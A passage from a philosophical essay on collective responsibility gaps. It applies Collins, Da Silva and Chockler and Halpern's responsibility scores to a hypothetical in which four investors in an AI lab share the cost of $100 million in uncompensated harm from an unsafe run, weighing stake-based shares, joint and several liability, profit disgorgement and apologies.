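Blame may also not cover all the harm. Collins (2017), in *Filling collective duty gaps*, considers groups that caused a harm even though too few members did anything bad enough to justify making them repair it individually. Her examples range from plane crashes to climate change. She thinks members can have duties to fill such gaps, and that these duties need not be unfair or too demanding but do need a positive justification. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, includes the case of an airliner that crashed on Mount Erebus in Antarctica. Several individuals were responsible, but their combined responsibility was not enough to address all the harm.

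The lab should pay first, since it carried out the run. Suppose it pays all it can and the victims are still $100 million short. In law, shareholders normally risk only what they have invested, so the victims probably could not sue the investors for the rest. But the investors might still have a moral duty to pay some of it. Unlike shares of blame, their payments have to add up to a fixed sum.

None of the formulas divides the $100 million well. Dividing it by stake would charge A $33 million, the largest share, although A did the most to prevent the harm. Scaling Chockler and Halpern's scores to add up to the loss would charge B $50 million, C and D $25 million each, and A nothing. B would then pay twice as much as C, even though C hid the review from B.

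American law takes a different approach when people injure someone together. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but if Billy has no money, a rule known as joint and several liability lets Ned recover the full $100 from Suzy instead of only a $50 share. The rule is meant to keep the victim from bearing the loss when one wrongdoer cannot pay.

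A similar rule would work fairly well for the investors. C should pay as much of the $100 million as it can. If it can afford only $60 million, B and D should cover the other $40 million and recover it from C later if they can. If D deliberately avoided reading A's message, it should pay more of this than B, provided it can afford to. A should pay last, because it would be unfair to charge it for a failure it tried to prevent.

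A may still owe something if it profited from the harm. Suppose the unsafe run raised the value of A's shares by $10 million. A did nothing wrong to get this gain, but keeping it would be hard to justify while the people whose injuries helped produce it go uncompensated. The same reason applies to the other three investors, whatever their share of the blame.

Some kinds of repair are not financial. C owes the victims and A an apology that only C can make. A can publish the review so that the victims learn what the investors knew before the vote. If the lab plans another run, all four should try again to pass the condition, and this time A should call B directly.
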